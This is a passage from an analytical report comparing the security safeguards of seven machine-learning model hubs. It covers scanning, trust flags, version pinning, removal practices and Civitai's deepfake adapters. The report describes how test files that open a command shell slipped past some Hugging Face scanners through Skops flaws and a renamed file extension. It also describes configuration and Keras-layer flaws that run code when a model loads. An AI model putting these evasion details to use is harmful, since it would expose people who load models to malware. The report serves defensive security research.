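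Nobody can set a date when a hub model stops working for people who have already downloaded it. This helps scientists repeat old experiments, but it also means a model can stay in use after it turns out to be unsafe. If the author deletes the repository, machines with a saved copy can keep running the model. A company might not notice the deletion until it sets up a new server, perhaps a year later.

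## Safeguards and hygiene across different hubs

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from Hugging Face. Other hubs differ from it in who may upload a model, what the hub checks and what users see before they load a model. A model that Hugging Face has flagged or removed may still be available elsewhere without a warning.

Siddiq and colleagues compared the safeguards of Hugging Face, ModelScope, OpenCSG, PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab in October 2025. They read each hub's documentation and policies, and checked its source code where public. If they couldn't confirm that a hub enforced a rule, they reported only what the hub had documented or what they could observe. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* covers Hugging Face, Kaggle, PyTorch Hub and two smaller hubs for TensorFlow and Keras models. Both studies found that Hugging Face had by far the most documented scanning,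 and neither covers Civitai.

### Seven hubs on the same points

These tables combine the two studies with the hubs' own documentation, some of which is newer than the studies. "None documented" means the hub doesn't publicly describe such a safeguard, though it may still have one.

| Hub | Who may upload | What the hub scans | Formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Anyone with an account | Every file, at each commit | Almost any, including pickle |
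| ModelScope | Anyone with an account | None documented | Several, including pickle, plus a required configuration file |
| Civitai | Anyone with an account | Model files, for viruses and unsafe pickle code | Mainly safetensors and pickle, with a format label |
| Kaggle | Anyone with an account | None documented | Standard formats such as SavedModel |
| PyTorch Hub | Anyone with a public GitHub project | None documented | No set format, but a loading script is required |
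| OpenCSG | Anyone with an account | None documented | No limit documented |
| OpenMMLab | Contributors whose changes the maintainers approve | None documented, but maintainers review changes | Models for its own libraries |

| Hub | Warnings users see | How to fix a version | How removal works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Badges on files and a message on the repository page | Commit hash | The owner deletes files, or the hub deletes or blocks the repository |
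| ModelScope | A message when a model needs custom code | Revision name | Not studied |
| Civitai | Scan results for each file | Version number and file hash | The hub withdraws the files but can keep a record |
| Kaggle | None documented | Version number | Not studied |
| PyTorch Hub | A question about whether to trust the project | Git branch or tag | GitHub or the project's owner removes it |
| OpenCSG | None documented | Git revision | Optional content moderation |
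| OpenMMLab | None documented | Git revision | The maintainers remove it |

None of the five hubs that Siddiq and colleagues reviewed isolates custom code in a sandbox, a closed environment that would keep the code away from the user's files.

### Scanning and warnings on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs three scanners. ClamAV looks for known malware, PickleScan examines the functions that pickle files import, and TruffleHog looks for passwords and keys uploaded by accident. The security companies Protect AI and JFrog also scan model files. The hub gives some organizations a "verified" badge, which confirms their identity but doesn't mean that anyone has checked their models.

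Scanning happens after upload. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, it can take a few minutes, and a file has no badge until the scan finishes. A file also has no badge if the scan fails, so users can't tell a delay from an error. If a scanner finds a suspicious file, the hub advises the owner to remove it. Once the owner does, the repository appears safe again, but an ordinary deletion leaves the file in the repository's history, so a project that pinned the earlier commit would keep downloading it.

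Someone who loads a model with a line of Python may never see the warnings on its web page. In the forum thread *Is there any way to get model scan results*, a user who downloaded models from the command line asked how to check them first. The answer was to request extra details through the API, which then includes scan results but returns 50 files at a time instead of the usual 1,000. Siddiq and colleagues also note that the example code on model cards has no warning beside it about the trust flag.

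Documentation can be out of date even on the best-documented hub. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* still describes safetensors as a new format that the company is "experimenting with", although it came out in 2022. Some safeguards are newer than both studies. According to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026), developers have been able to publish models from automated build systems since June 2026 without storing an access token there that attackers could steal.

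### What happened when researchers tested the scanners

Outside researchers are known to have tested the scanners of only one of the seven hubs, Hugging Face. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* describes a test in which researchers, with the company's permission, uploaded seven harmful files and four harmless ones. Each harmful file opened a command shell when loaded. Most used flaws the researchers had found in Keras and in Skops, a format Hugging Face promotes as a secure way to share models. The flaws had been public for several weeks, so the scanners' developers had had time to respond.

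| Files | "Unsafe" | "Safe" | No final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 harmful | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 harmless | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Both harmful files labeled "Safe" were in the Skops format. Protect AI's scanner reported "No issue" and JFrog's reported "not a model", although neither could check the files properly. Skops is also missing from the list of formats in JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, which describes the company's scanning product.

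PickleScan missed a malicious pickle file because its name ended in `.skops`. It caught the same file when the researchers uploaded it with the ending `.pkl`. Protect AI's and JFrog's scanners had caught the original upload. The hub shows the most severe result from any scanner, so it can still flag a file that one scanner misses.

The same rule also spreads false alarms. The two harmless files labeled "Unsafe" were Keras models with a Lambda layer that did nothing. JFrog flagged them as unsafe, although Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes JFrog's tool as designed to reduce false positives.

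Eleven files are too few to estimate how often the scanners fail, and the researchers deliberately chose unusual attacks. Misleading labels still matter, because people rely on the scans. Of 53 survey participants who had loaded or shared models, 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that scans.

Siddiq and colleagues, by contrast, conclude from Hugging Face that technical defenses alone don't change how developers behave, because careless code is still common there despite the scanning. But the hub's scanners check for malicious files and leaked passwords, not careless programming, so the amount of careless code is a poor test of whether they work.

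### Hubs that rely on users or reviewers

On ModelScope, users mostly have to judge the code themselves. *ModelScope从modelhub直接下载的模型需要通过vllm部署的时候需要在什么地方设置?* (防火防爆, 2024) is a question from a user who had downloaded a language model and then got an error message with instructions to read its code and set the trust flag. The user asked where to set the flag. The reply was a command for another model with the flag turned on, with no mention of reading the code.

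ModelScope has since changed how the flag works. In version 1.37.1 of its library, released in May 2026, the flag is off by default but turns on automatically for models from certain trusted owners, according to a NetEase article. This spares users a decision that most can't make well. However, an attacker who took over a trusted account would no longer need the user's permission to run code.

The library has also had a flaw in how it read models' configuration files. OSV's *CVE-2026-84202* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, describes how versions up to 1.40.0 could create Python objects while reading these files. An attacker could put instructions in the configuration that would run when somebody loaded the model, even if its weights contained no code.

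ModelScope users can specify which revision of a model to download, and Alibaba's *Source code for swift.hub.snapshot_download* includes a check that the files arrived intact. The check doesn't establish whether the files were safe to begin with. A revision may be a branch, which the owner can keep changing. According to Alibaba's *Source code for swift.hub.api*, uploading a model under a new revision name creates a branch with that name.

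PyTorch Hub's maintainers approve entries on its official list, but the loading function also accepts public GitHub projects that aren't on the list. PyTorch's documentation warns that "models are programs", and the software can prompt users to confirm that they trust a project. Even if a user always loads the same version of a project's code, the weights may change, because the code may download them from another address.

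OpenMMLab is the only one of the seven hubs where maintainers have to approve every contribution. This should stop an unknown account from publishing malware directly, but a reviewer can still miss a well-hidden attack. Reviewing every contribution would also be hard at the scale of Hugging Face. OpenCSG allows open uploads and relies mainly on community guidelines.

### Civitai's image models and adapters

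Civitai focuses on image generation, and most of its files are adapters. An adapter is a small file that changes what a larger model, called a checkpoint, can draw. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counts 232,164 items published between November 2022 and January 2025, of which 94.04% were adapters and 4.28% were checkpoints.

The usual kind of adapter is a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Instead of storing a new version of a large table of weights *W*, it stores two much smaller tables, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to the original:

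*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096, the adapter contains 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of that. People can therefore train an adapter with little compute, often on a small set of pictures of one person or style, and share it as a small file.

Civitai's *Model versions* describes the record for each file, including its format, its hashes, and the results of a virus scan and a pickle scan. *ModelClamScan* identifies ClamAV as a malware scanner that Civitai offers for model files. The sample record is for a safetensors checkpoint with 215,627 downloads, and both scan results are "Success". The pickle scan result is not very informative, since a safetensors file contains no pickle. No published test shows how many harmful files Civitai's scanners catch.

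These scans also can't show what pictures an adapter will produce. Civitai and similar sites still rely heavily on the uploader's description, tags and sample images, according to *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026). Leaving out a person's name can make an adapter much harder for moderators to find.

That paper cites a study of 221,304 Civitai items in which 33,804 (15.27%) were flagged as targeting real people. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* estimates that about 15% of adapters imitate particular individuals. Because the two figures are so close, they may come from overlapping data and shouldn't count as independent findings. Neither figure measures how many of the adapters people used for sexual images.

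*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found such models by collecting those that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", after an initial check showed that nearly all of them were meant to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people. This method misses models whose uploaders avoid the tag. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) instead studied bounties, which are rewards that Civitai users offer for making something they want. Most bounties were for a LoRA, which the buyer can reuse and share after the request is filled.

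The deleted models that imitated real people, described earlier, numbered at least 50,000, more than the 33,804 in the cited study. Either the study missed many, or people uploaded more after the researchers collected their data.

### Kaggle's models and notebooks

Kaggle is much better known for data than for models. According to Zhao and colleagues, it had 355,251 datasets and 5,932 models in July 2024. It took over TensorFlow Hub's collection in 2023. Users can upload models publicly or privately.

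Many people use models from Kaggle in a Kaggle notebook, a page for writing and running code on the company's computers. A malicious model run there doesn't have direct access to the user's own machine. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* treats this isolation and the use of standard formats as Kaggle's main protections, since the company doesn't document any malware or pickle scanning of uploaded models.

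Even in an isolated notebook, malicious code could read any private data or access keys that the user had put there, and send them elsewhere if the notebook had internet access. The notebook does not protect someone who downloads the model and runs it on a laptop.

Standard formats don't remove all the risk either. TensorFlow's developers warn against loading untrusted models in their SavedModel format, and a study by Zhu and colleagues showed that TensorFlow models can access files and the network when they run. Keras's newer format had a similar problem. It describes a model's layers in a text file, and an attacker could list, as one of those layers, a Python function that starts other programs. Keras would then run the function while loading the model. Version 3.9 blocked this attack, but several versions from 2023 were still downloaded more than most newer ones.

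### How removals differ

Hubs remove some models for malware and others for their content, and content decisions can be much harder. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes an early case on Hugging Face. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher, uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on more than 130 million posts from an extremist message board. The hub had no content policy that covered it. Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive said the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the features that let visitors try it on the site. Hugging Face staff eventually blocked all access to it.

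When a hub hosts malware, other companies may also need to act. The fake Qwen2 model mentioned earlier connected to a server at AWS, Amazon's cloud company. Ali and Case reported the model to Hugging Face and the server to AWS, and both companies acted. Removing the model prevented new downloads, while shutting down a server can also cut off copies that are already running.

Civitai's records can show that moderators removed a model. If they archive it, its files and download link disappear from the record, and if they take it down, the preview images disappear too. In both cases the record shows the model's new status, so a researcher could count removals more easily than on Hugging Face, where a deleted repository often leaves only a "not found" error. The count would still miss models that Civitai had deleted entirely.

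### Which hubs researchers have measured

| Hub | Main documented safeguard | Outside test of the safeguard | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Several scanners | Yes | Formats, malware, custom code, documentation, licenses and downloads |
| ModelScope | Trust flag | None known | Custom code and one malware scan |
| Civitai | File scans and content moderation | None known | Mostly adapters that imitate real people |
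| Kaggle | Notebook isolation | None known | One malware scan |
| PyTorch Hub | Question about trust | None known | Code in 26 repositories |
| OpenCSG | Community guidelines | None known | Custom code |
| OpenMMLab | Review by maintainers | None known | Code in 16 repositories |

The table covers only the main published work on each hub, and the largest gaps in security research are for Kaggle and Civitai. Ali and Case found no malicious models among the 10,000 they scanned on Kaggle. At Hugging Face's rate, they would have expected about four, and the chance of finding none would have been about one in fifty, so Kaggle's rate was probably lower. There seems to be no comparable count of malicious files for Civitai.

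### Why raw rates cannot be compared

Researchers don't always count the same thing. Zhao and colleagues list 2,404 models for OpenMMLab and 52 for PyTorch Hub in July 2024, while Siddiq and colleagues list 16 repositories for OpenMMLab and 26 for PyTorch Hub about a year later. OpenMMLab almost certainly didn't lose 99% of its models. The two studies probably used different units, since one OpenMMLab repository can hold the code for a whole family of models.

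Percentages for small hubs are also unstable. One more faulty repository would raise PyTorch Hub's rate by almost 4 percentage points, but would raise the rate among the 36,697 Hugging Face repositories with custom code by less than 0.003 points.

A repository with more code is more likely to contain at least one problem, even if its authors are just as careful. If each file has a chance *q* of producing a warning, independently of the others, the chance that a repository of *n* files has at least one is:

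1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* at 1%, a repository with two files has a 2% chance of a warning, and one with 60 files has a 45% chance. A similar effect may explain much of the gap between hubs. Bandit found about 53 `assert` statements per repository on OpenMMLab and two per custom-code repository on Hugging Face, which suggests OpenMMLab's repositories contain far more code. Siddiq and colleagues link PyTorch Hub's high rates to its weak safeguards, but their data can't be used to separate the effect of safeguards from that of project size.

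Copying between hubs distorts the rates further. Suppose one hub has 100 repositories, two of them faulty. A second hub has 20 sound repositories of its own and copies ten from the first, including the two faulty ones. The second hub's rate is 2 out of 30, or 6.7%, compared with 2% on the first, although nobody on the second hub wrote any faulty code. OpenCSG is the clearest real case, since most of its custom-code repositories probably come from mass copying.

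Better checking can make a hub look worse. If two hubs host equally many malicious models and only one scans for them, only that one will report any. Labels have the same effect on counts that rely on them. *Deepfakes on Demand* focuses on Civitai partly because the site's tags made deepfake models easy to find, while Hugging Face had no equivalent system. A count based on tags would therefore make Civitai look worse even if both sites hosted the same models.

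Fast removals have the opposite effect, because a snapshot misses malware that a hub has already deleted. Another hub that copied the files before the deletion may appear to have more malware than the original hub.

To compare hubs fairly, researchers would need to run the same scanner on new uploads to every hub during the same weeks and have people review the flags. They would need to count exact copies separately and compare models of the same type and similar size. They could also upload the same harmless test files to each hub, with permission, and record which files the hub flagged, how long this took and what warning a user saw. This would test the safeguards directly, without depending on how many attackers chose each hub.
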